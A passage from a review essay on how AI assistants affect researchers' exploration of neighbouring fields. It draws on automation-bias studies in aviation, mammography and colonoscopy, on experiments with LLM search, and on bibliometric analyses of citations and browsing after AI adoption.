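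The effect of this AI depended on how separate its ten decisions were from the rest. Each decision depends on ten decisions, counting itself. When at least eight of those, on average, were in the same half of the strategy, light or moderate use of AI improved the community's final results. With seven or fewer, AI brought little or no benefit, and heavy use did harm. The variety of strategies fell by an average of 25%, and it fell even in settings where results improved, so losing variety does not always harm science.

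AI was most useful to researchers with narrow expertise. Those who could change only five of the 20 decisions by themselves kept a small benefit to the end. Those who could change 15 got a fast start with AI but often ended up worse off, because everyone settled on the same decent strategy too early. This is mildly encouraging for people who consult an assistant about fields they don't know.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried an AI that considered all of a researcher's existing decisions and recommended the best single change, and it helped across a much wider range of problems. Real assistants can also tailor their advice, but only to what users tell them, and they are sometimes wrong. A more basic limitation is that the simulation lists all 20 decisions from the start, so it can show a community neglecting a known option but not failing to realise that an option exists.

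Other scholars question whether AI itself is the problem. In a debate published by Binz et al. (2025), one group of researchers argues that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with human collaborators. Messeri and Crockett accept that the older illusions are not unique to AI, but they expect the consequences to be worse because AI will affect so many fields at once. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that the danger comes from researchers substituting plausible output for their own understanding, not from using a model as such.

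*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that institutions may accept an AI's text as a scholarly achievement even if nobody involved has any illusion about it. Conversely, an overconfident researcher may do little damage if they label the AI's output as a lead to check and keep the counterexamples in view.

Some researchers already try to work this way. AI wrote all but one section of the machine-learning paper *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026). In that section, the human authors cite Messeri and Crockett's warning. They inspected the theorems, experimental logs and claims of novelty by hand, told the AI to weaken or remove poorly supported claims, and invited specialists to criticise the result. Inviting specialists may be the most useful of these precautions against unknown unknowns, because people who check their own claims of novelty can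 compare them only with work they find.

### Do people stop too soon?

Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that a plausible and satisfying explanation may lead some scientists not to look deeper. Their essay offers historical examples but does not measure this effect. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so an incomplete one is not necessarily an illusion. He recommends preregistration and formal models to expose mistaken beliefs. The patient safety researcher could use these to find out that her theory about tired nurses is wrong, but she would not learn about a method she had never heard of.

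Browsing records come closer to measuring when people stop searching. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) tracked 308 Americans who had installed recording software in Chrome. Those who used language models visited about six websites on average in sessions with a model but no search engine, about 17 in sessions with only a search engine, and about 21 in sessions with both. People may stop once a model gives them an answer, but they may also have had easier questions in those sessions, and they visited about as few websites in sessions with neither tool.

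In a larger panel covering 2019 to 2024, people visited more different websites each week after they began using language models, and the increase lasted. This counts against the idea that assistants generally make people explore less, although people may have started using them when they had more to look up. The records also do not distinguish a shop from a scientific paper or show what people failed to find.

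Allu and Kagan used a fixed catalogue of event listings in their experiment, so they knew which listings people had not seen. But they did not test whether people stopped looking because they felt well informed.

A direct test would give researchers a problem whose best solution lies in another field and let them use either an assistant or a search engine until they chose to stop. The experimenters would record how well informed people felt when they stopped and whether they had found the solution. If those who felt best informed stopped earliest and missed it most often, the worry would have solid support. The test should also give people something else worth doing, because stopping is often sensible when reading every answer in full would mean covering fewer subjects.

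## Missing what the machine does not flag: cockpits, clinics and AI search

People can also stop looking because they believe a machine is doing it for them, whether or not they feel well informed. Psychologists have studied this mainly in aviation and medicine, where they can compare what people noticed with what they could have noticed.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. If the patient safety researcher's assistant gives her a wrong formula for a margin of error and she publishes the result, she has made a commission error. If the assistant never mentions ecology and she never looks there, her mistake is closer to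 an omission error. She or a reviewer can test the formula because it is on the page, but nothing on the page would prompt anyone to check for a missing field.

### Six events that the aid did not announce

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known measurement of omission errors. Skitka's NASA report gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They mainly had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. These events happened 100 times in all.

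Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges on the same screen were always right.

On average, students without the aid noticed 97% of the six unannounced events, missing 0.18, and students with it noticed 59%, missing 2.44. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly, about two fewer on the unannounced events and about four fewer when the aid gave wrong instructions. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of the flights as a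 whole.

The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not trust it blindly. Those who felt they could hand over responsibility to it made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44). Skitka also writes in the text that students who thought the aid more reliable made fewer errors, but her table suggests that they made more.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 new students. Some worked in pairs, although the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Some were told they must check every instruction from the aid, and others had a lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies detectably changed that number. But the lesson reduced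 commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59.

It makes sense that the lesson helped only with commission errors. A student who has been warned about them can apply the warning each time an instruction appears. A warning about omissions is hard to act on because it applies equally at every moment, and the word "Verify" could not appear beside an announcement the aid never made. Disclaimers that tell chatbot users to check answers have the same limitation.

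### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained the errors in terms of attention. Automation complacency means checking a task less because a usually reliable machine is handling it. It appears when people have several things to do at once and checking the machine competes with their other work. Steady reliability makes it worse, since people who rarely see a failure have little reason to look for one.

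Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone does not prevent this. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that instructions do not prevent omission and commission errors either, and that both teams and individuals make them. However, trainees who experience the aid's failures during training check it more carefully afterwards than those who only hear about them.

On this account, complacency can come from a sensible decision rather than laziness, because attention is limited and it is often right to move it away from something a machine does well. Researchers have limited attention too, and searching neighbouring fields is hardly ever their main task. It competes with analysis, teaching and paper deadlines, so if an assistant appears to be covering it, researchers will probably drop it early.

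### Cancers without a mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 trained film readers software that marks areas of a breast X-ray that might show cancer. The readers used it to decide whether to recall each of 60 women for further tests, 30 of whom had cancer. Alberdi and colleagues had chosen cases on which the software did badly. It marked only the wrong places in 11 of the cancer cases and marked nothing in nine.

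The readers recalled so few of these cancers that the cases might have been too hard. To check this, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers, who did not have the software.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
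| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% |

Readers without the software recalled more than twice as many of the unmarked cancers. Experienced readers who knew where to look judged that some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

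As the table shows, the readers with the software recalled fewer cases of every kind, including cancers that the software had marked correctly. Without the software, the odds of a recall were 2.1 times as high for correctly marked cancers and 2.4 times as high for the visible unmarked ones. This weakens the comparison, because much of the gap could reflect a difference between the two groups of readers, one of twelve radiologists and the other of six. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign the readers at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

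An earlier and larger trial avoided this problem by showing 50 readers the same 180 cases both with and without the software. It found that the software had no significant effect on how many cancers or how many healthy women they recalled. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in that trial, so even if it made readers more likely to miss those, the average might not have shown it.

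Alberdi and colleagues think that readers took a lack of marks as a sign that a case was healthy. This was reasonable, given what they had seen before. The software was oversensitive and put about two marks on a typical case, so a film with none stood out. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, so the risk that an unmarked film showed cancer had roughly doubled. Few readers seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought that the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial.

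The absence of marks could have misled readers in two ways. They might have stopped searching too early, even though they had been trained to examine the films before looking at the software's output. Or they might have noticed something odd but dismissed it as harmless because the software had not marked it. A researcher could make the second mistake too. Suppose the patient safety researcher vaguely remembers a radio programme about counting beetles and wonders whether it is relevant to her list. If her assistant's long and competent answer doesn't mention beetles, she may drop the idea.

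Concluding that ecology is irrelevant because an assistant did not mention it would be a worse inference than the film readers made. The software had scanned every film for cancer, so an unmarked film was some evidence that the patient did not have it. An assistant that has ranked 60 kinds of error by severity may not have considered ecology at all, so the omission is almost no evidence about whether the field is relevant.

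### Endoscopists on the days without AI

In the flight and mammography experiments, people made omission errors while a machine was helping them. Habitual use might also leave people less observant when the machine is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

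Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done in the three months after, on days when AI was not used. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The estimated fall is six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

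The fall may have mattered less for patients than it first appears. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), and they found six cancers before and eight after. But these numbers are too small to rule out a serious effect.

The main objection is that something other than AI may have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study was not randomised and compared two short periods in one country, so a seasonal pattern, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain the result. Patients examined after AI was introduced were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but more than a third of cases had no recorded reason for the examination. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by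 Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suspects that workload was the cause. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. The true rise was probably larger, since the second figure omits each clinic's first 100.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory.

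| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last stages after adjustment for patient differences. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but there was no clear sign that they kept the gain or lost skill. Three of them did few colonoscopies in the last stage (14, 17 and 25), so the study could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

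Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill could disappear once people stop using the system. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen while a detection system was running, a habit that could carry over to the next day. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the system, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

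Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, but the study included only six doctors.

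One long-term worry is that researchers who can always ask an assistant will become worse at noticing things for themselves. This evidence shows that such a loss is possible in a skill practised daily for decades, but that it does not always happen. The trainees' results are also consistent with people learning from a machine that points things out to them.

### Wrong answers from a language model

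Research on language models has concentrated on commission errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some had a search engine, and others had a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly. On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the language model group took about half as long.

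For the last pair, Spatharioti and colleagues chose a car that the model tended to get wrong. It often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats down. Only 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Yet the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

Each person's choice followed the answers they received, and nobody who saw a wrong answer went back to check it. Of the 51 people who used the model, 30 asked a single question. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Most of those 23 had pasted in the task as it stood, while the seven who received a correct answer had tended to put it in their own words. Another ten people asked two questions, and four of them ended up with wrong answers and chose the wrong car. The remaining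 eleven asked at least four questions each, received accurate answers and chose correctly.

In a second experiment with 120 people, the tool highlighted in red any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with the red warning, and 58% when the tool also highlighted the more probable figures in green. The highlighting worked mainly because it led people to ask again. Their second question was also more likely to succeed than it would be in real life, because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about that pair.

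The models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current assistant that looks up the specifications would be less likely to make this mistake. People may still fail to check answers after the models improve, since they tend to check less when a tool is steadily reliable. Red highlighting helps with errors of commission, such as a doubtful number, but it can't flag a paragraph about ecologists that the model left out.

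*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their ordinary work rather than on a set task. People who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are correlations between self-reports, so easier or less important tasks may have both required less thought and given people more reason to trust the AI. The survey did not test whether anyone had missed something.

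Many of the workers also said that their effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it. Verification should catch many commission errors, but it starts from what the AI has produced, so someone who checks every sentence of an answer can still miss what the answer leaves out. When people gathered the information themselves, they at least came across other material along the way.

### How far the comparison with pilots and radiologists goes

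The students in the simulator had a map and four gauges to watch, and they knew what a waypoint looked like and what a red gauge meant. Radiologists know they are looking for cancer, and a biopsy or later scan can show whether they missed one. A researcher who wants to know about neighbouring fields has no list of fields to check and no instrument that is always right. Nobody can calculate what share of the relevant fields she noticed, because the total is unknown.

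This makes the researcher's position worse in one respect. The students could have caught every omission by looking at another part of the screen, but she would have to search 199 fields and would probably never find out if she missed one. She therefore has less chance to learn from experience how often her assistant leaves something out, and such experience seems to make trainees more careful.

In another respect, the researcher has much less to lose. Skitka defines an omission error as one that happens *because* the aid failed to detect something. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events, so an aid that made them less watchful could cause them to miss many more. If the researcher would have had only a 5% chance of noticing the ecologists' method without an assistant, complacency can lower that chance by at most five percentage points, and an occasional useful suggestion could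 easily make up for that.

Whether an assistant helps on balance depends on how likely the researcher was to notice the relevant field without it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the assistant mentions the field, unprompted, in 20% of cases, and she always notices when it does. Suppose also that in the other 80%, relying on it multiplies her own chance of noticing the field by 0.61, the same proportional drop as in the flight simulator, where 97% fell to 59%. If her chance without the assistant was 5%, it rises to 20% + 0.8 × 0.61 × 5%, or about 22%. If it was 60%, it falls to about 49%. Under these assumptions, the assistant helps anyone whose chance without it was below about 39%.

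For a field that a researcher has never heard of, the starting chance is usually far below that. Omission errors are a more serious worry where people already had a good way of noticing things. An experienced reviewer who used to check the reference lists of every important paper might rely on an AI literature search instead, and would then miss whatever the tool failed to return. This reviewer's situation is close to that of the radiologists, because the reviewer knows what a relevant paper looks like and had a routine for finding it.

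Other checks happen by accident. A few years ago, the patient safety researcher might have taken her table to the hospital's statistician to ask for a margin of error, and the statistician might well have noticed the kinds of error reported only once. Now the assistant supplies the formula, so she has no reason to see the statistician. None of these studies measured how often people lose such checks. Reviewing the assistant's answer would not reveal the loss, because the answer was correct.

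## What researchers study, read and cite once they use AI

Almost every scientific paper lists its references, so if a new tool changes what researchers notice, the change may be visible across millions of published papers. These lists cover working scientists and their real projects, unlike the experiments on students and pilots. But the scientists weren't randomly assigned to use the tool or not, and a reference list doesn't include what they failed to find.

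### When journals went online

Scholars argued over this kind of evidence years before chatbots, when journals moved from paper to the web. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) combined a database of 34 million articles with records of when journal issues went online, and compared each journal with itself as more of its back issues became available. Its model predicted that putting five more years of an average journal's issues online would cut the number of its articles cited at least once in a year from about 600 to 200. References also became more recent, and more of them went to the same few articles.

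Evans suggested that "one of the chief values of print library research is poor indexing." Someone leafing through a bound volume has to pass unrelated articles, while someone who searches and follows links soon reaches what colleagues already cite. The Scholarly Kitchen's *online journal paradox* (2008) blamed the search tools that came with online access, such as ranking by relevance, rather than the access itself.

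*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) replied with data on more than 27 million papers. The share of medical papers that received 80% of citations rose from 24% for those published in 1990 to 33% for those published in 2005, which means citations became less concentrated. The same happened in the natural and social sciences, but not in the humanities. The paper also cited earlier work showing that references were getting older, and *A Century of Science* (2017) later reported that their average age doubled between 1900 and 2015.

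Both sides could be right. Evans agreed that researchers cited more distinct articles every year, but estimated that they would have cited still more if journals had stayed on paper. Larivière and colleagues had no data on which articles were online, but argued that most journals were online by then, so an effect that didn't show in the totals must be marginal or an artefact. But the literature was also growing, which could have hidden a real effect. The studies of AI have the same two weaknesses. Overall trends can't isolate the effect of a tool, and comparisons of users with non-users can't show where science as a whole is heading.

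### AI as a research method

Evans later co-wrote *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to detect, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI in their research. On 1,320 papers labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. It classified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI.

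Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Taken together, however, the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than those that did not.

Hao and colleagues call this range "knowledge extent". They converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. In each discipline, they drew a random sample of 1,000 papers that used AI, averaged the embeddings to find the centre, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, did the same for papers that didn't use AI, and compared the medians.

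In a toy example, five papers sit on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their centre is at 3 and the furthest paper is 2 away, so the extent is 2. If the last paper moves from 5 to 15, the centre moves to 5 and the extent rises to 10, although the other four papers have not changed. Sets that cover different numbers of topics can also have the same extent. Papers at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have an extent of 5, and so do three papers at 0 and three at 10, although the second set covers only two topics.

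In a sample of 1,000 papers, then, one eccentric paper determines the result. Drawing many samples makes the number more stable, but it still describes the eccentric papers, not the typical ones. Hao and colleagues partly address this problem with a second measure, entropy, which reflects how evenly papers spread over the whole space. AI papers had lower entropy too, in all six disciplines. When they split the disciplines into more than 200 subfields, AI papers had a smaller extent in over 70% of them.

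Their abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but the figure is a distance rather than a volume, and it compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Adding 310,957 fairly central papers to 41 million others doesn't remove any of the outlying ones, so science as a whole narrows only if AI papers replace more unusual work. That probably happens to some extent, because a scientist who spends a year training a neural network can't spend the same year on something else, but the 4.63% doesn't measure it. It would also help to compare AI papers with papers that share some other method, since papers that all use electron microscopes presumably cover a narrower range than papers with no method in common. Abstracts that all mention neural networks will also tend to have similar embeddings, whatever else they are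 about.

Hao and colleagues' other main finding is that papers citing the same earlier paper cite one another less often when that earlier paper is AI research. They measured this by counting the pairs linked by a citation as a share of all possible pairs. If ten papers cite the same original, there are 45 possible pairs, so nine linked pairs would give a score of 20%. Papers that cite AI research scored 22% lower, which in this example would mean about seven linked pairs instead of nine. Hao and colleagues interpret this as "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around popular topics without taking much notice of each other.

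The low engagement could be partly a good sign, if it comes from methods reaching distant fields. A new method for classifying images, for example, might attract citations from cancer researchers and geologists, who have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the study also found that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a range 3.46% wider than a non-AI paper and the papers citing it.

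Hao and colleagues also looked for researchers who were unaware of nearly identical work. Among pairs of papers that cited the same original, those that did not cite each other were usually further apart in topic than those that did. But the very closest pairs did not cite each other, which may mean that two teams overlooked each other's work. This comparison exaggerates the problem because pairs that did not cite each other were about ten times as common, and the closest pair in a larger collection tends to be closer by chance.

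The study counts AI as a research method, and most of the period it covers came before chatbots, so it has little to do with using an assistant to explore the literature. The 15 most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Language models were also among them, but a scientist who asks an assistant what to read, and doesn't mention it in the abstract, counts as not using AI. The results bear more directly on Messeri and Crockett's prediction that science will drift towards the questions AI tools can handle. Data availability best predicted where AI papers clustered, while a topic's earlier impact and funding hardly mattered. Publication records can't show whether the scientists believed they were exploring everything, which the illusion of exploratory breadth requires.

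*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) analysed 227 million works in 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, using a language model to separate research that used AI as a method from research that only mentioned it. It also found that research using AI was more concentrated in a few topics. That research cited more computer science than other research did, but not more work from other outside fields.

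An AI tool can also draw scientists towards neglected topics if it supplies data that they lacked. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, the system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, since AlphaFold2 made data plentiful where they had been scarce.

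### Readers who arrived from Bing

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the use of AI for reading. The researchers obtained records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post papers before publication. The records include the website each reader came from. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, while Google's search engine had nothing similar in wide use. The researchers could therefore compare changes among readers who came from Bing with changes among those who came from Google.

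Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that readers from Bing opened books 26.3% more often than they would have if their views of books had changed by the same percentage as those of readers from Google. They suspect this is because Bing's chatbot could find relevant passages deep inside long texts. Readers from Bing also moved towards papers with fewer citations and towards newer papers, as the median age fell by 0.18 years (about two months).

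This is better evidence than a comparison of people who like chatbots with people who don't, because Microsoft chose the date. But a reader arriving from Bing may have clicked on an ordinary search result, and the chatbot may have attracted new kinds of users to Bing.

Kusumegi and colleagues also studied whether citations changed, using 101.6 million citations in preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). They looked for abstracts whose wording resembled GPT-3.5's and treated an author's first such abstract as the point when the author adopted a language model. They then compared changes in adopters' references with changes in those of similar non-adopters.

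| Change after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books cited | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (may be chance) | +11.9% |
| Median age of references, in years | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Citation impact of the works cited | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (may be chance) | −2.3% |

Citations changed in the same direction as reading, which makes both results more believable. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that language models caused the change in citations. They applied their detector only to abstracts, and it misses people who edit the model's text heavily and can't identify which co-author used the model. People who choose to use language models may differ from those who do not. The date of adoption is also suspect, because an author entering a productive period submits more papers and so has more chances of being detected. The data end in mid-2024,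 before the release of models that reason at length or carry out long literature searches by themselves.

Kusumegi and colleagues describe the changes as a shift towards "a more diverse knowledge base", which is generous. They count younger references as a sign that science is broadening, whereas Evans treated them as a sign that it was narrowing. The second and third rows of the table are probably not independent, since a paper published last year has had little time to collect citations. Still, the results are evidence against the fear that language models direct everyone to the same famous papers.

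Kusumegi and colleagues' three measures also do not show that anyone read outside their own field, since a little-cited paper can come from the researcher's own field. If the patient safety researcher's assistant finds her three recent, little-cited preprints on incident reporting, her references become younger and less cited, but she still knows nothing about ecology. Chao's article on unseen species dates from 1984 and is a standard reference, so citing it would make her references older and more heavily cited. Her most valuable discovery would therefore count as a loss of diversity on two of the three measures.

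Other studies suggest that models left to choose references tend to pick prominent work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models' recommendations broadly resembled human citation habits, but leaned more towards high-impact papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models were given 30 papers at a time and could cite at most ten. All of them concentrated their citations on certain papers and kept leaving out others, while human experts given the same 53 tasks showed no comparable pattern. Invented references also favour prominent researchers. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), when a made-up reference names real researchers, they have 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references.

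These findings may be consistent with the results for Bing. A chatbot attached to a search engine retrieves current pages instead of relying on its training, and its user then decides what to open. If that explains the difference, a researcher who wants to avoid the usual famous papers should have the assistant search rather than answer from memory. The difference could also come from how each study measured prominence.

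### References and fields since 2022

To find out whether researchers read more widely, we need a measure that accounts for fields, such as the commonly used Rao–Stirling index. For each pair of fields in a reference list, the index multiplies the two fields' shares of the list by the distance between the fields. It then adds up the results, counting each pair in both directions. Fields are close if the same papers often cite both.

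If the distance between nursing and pharmacology is 0.2 and between nursing and ecology is 0.9, a paper that cites nursing and pharmacology equally scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A paper with 19 references to nursing and one to ecology scores 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.086. The index ranks the first paper as more diverse, although the one ecology reference might matter more than all the other references in both papers. The index can detect a general change in reading habits, but it can't show whether a researcher has found one important source.

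Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, used this index on 69,209 papers in health informatics, a field close to the patient safety researcher's own. They trained a classifier to tell original abstracts from versions a language model had rewritten, and used it to sort papers published since ChatGPT's release. The papers with signs of AI writing had longer reference lists that drew on a more diverse set of topics. The papers themselves each covered fewer topics, in wording closer to the norm for those topics.

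Feng and colleagues suggest that language models may make it easier to explore neighbouring literatures. They also warn that a longer and more varied reference list does not necessarily mean deeper reading, since some citations are only loosely connected to the claims they support. Authors who ask an assistant for a few more references may well get varied ones but may not read them. The study compares different papers at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the same authors cited more narrowly before.

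*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine, through their publication histories. It compared their publications after 2022 with a continuation of the 2011–2022 trend. The share of references to work outside a paper's own field reached 37.4% in 2025, about two percentage points above the trend. The share of scientists who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, and the average number of fields a scientist published in rose from 2.3 to 2.8.

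Zheng and colleagues also compared each paper's references with those in its author's papers from the previous three years. The distance between the two sets fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025. The rise clearly reversed the earlier decline, but it left the distance only slightly above its 2011 level.

Part of the increase may come from how Zheng and colleagues chose their sample. They included only scientists with at least three papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, between 2023 and 2025. This favours people who were unusually productive in those years, and people who publish more tend to touch more fields. The increase remained when they controlled for the number of papers, so the sampling is less likely to explain all of it.

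It is also unclear how much of the change AI caused. The scientists whose recent papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing had broader interests than similar colleagues well before 2023, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues conclude that broad-minded scientists were more likely to take up the tools, and that the tools may then have reinforced their habits. Young scientists showed more signs of AI writing than their seniors but hardly changed how far they ventured from their earlier reading, so the increase was mostly among established scientists. Zheng and colleagues point out that young scientists have to build a recognisable speciality to win jobs and grants, so their freedom to use what an assistant shows them may matter as much as access to the assistant.

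The share of papers with at least one co-author from another field rose from 70.1% in 2022 to 76.0% in 2025, which partly eases the worry that researchers with an assistant will stop consulting colleagues such as the hospital statistician. However, among scientists whose writing showed strong signs of AI use, the breadth of their work depended less on the breadth of their collaborators, and this link weakened further after 2022. Some of them may be getting from an assistant what they would once have got from a colleague. Co-authorship data also miss the informal conversations in which a statistician happens to notice something.

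In a smaller study, *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled 47,959 articles published in six fields between 2010 and 2025 and found no clear break after 2022. From 2010 to 2022, the topics within each paper became slightly closer together, while the range of work that papers cited stayed the same or widened a little. Teams grew by an estimated 37%. After 2022, papers did not depart systematically from these trends, and subfields that had used more AI in the past did not change more than others. That last result is weak evidence about the effect of assistants, because a subfield can take up chatbots without having used much machine learning before.

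Focused papers with broad references were therefore already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so language models may not have caused the pattern that Feng and colleagues found. Nee and colleagues also reconstructed the publication histories of about 1,750 scientists. Scientists in 2023–2025 had covered a wider range of topics in the previous five years than scientists in 2010–2014 had. Across each scientist's last ten papers, however, the increase was half as large and could have been due to chance. So scientists may have covered more topics recently mainly because they published more papers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding, because their much larger sample could detect a modest change that Nee and colleagues would miss.

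### Browsing after people adopt a language model

Citations appear months or years after the reading behind them. Gholami and colleagues collected browsing records, which are more immediate but cover the general public rather than scientists. In the larger of their two panels, 4,394 people took up language models between August 2023 and January 2024, meaning they used one for three weeks in a row. In a week with one visit to a language model, these people went to about 2.4 more websites than in a week with none, not counting search engines and the models themselves. The comparison controls for who the person was and how often they checked their email, a rough sign of how active they were online, but not for how much they had to look up.

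In the smaller panel, people visited far fewer websites in sessions with only a language model than in sessions with only a search engine. Most of this gap disappeared when Gholami and colleagues controlled for session length and compared each person with themselves. When people relied on a model, they seem to have finished sooner rather than explored less per minute. After the same adjustments, sessions that combined the two tools still covered about two more websites than sessions with search alone.

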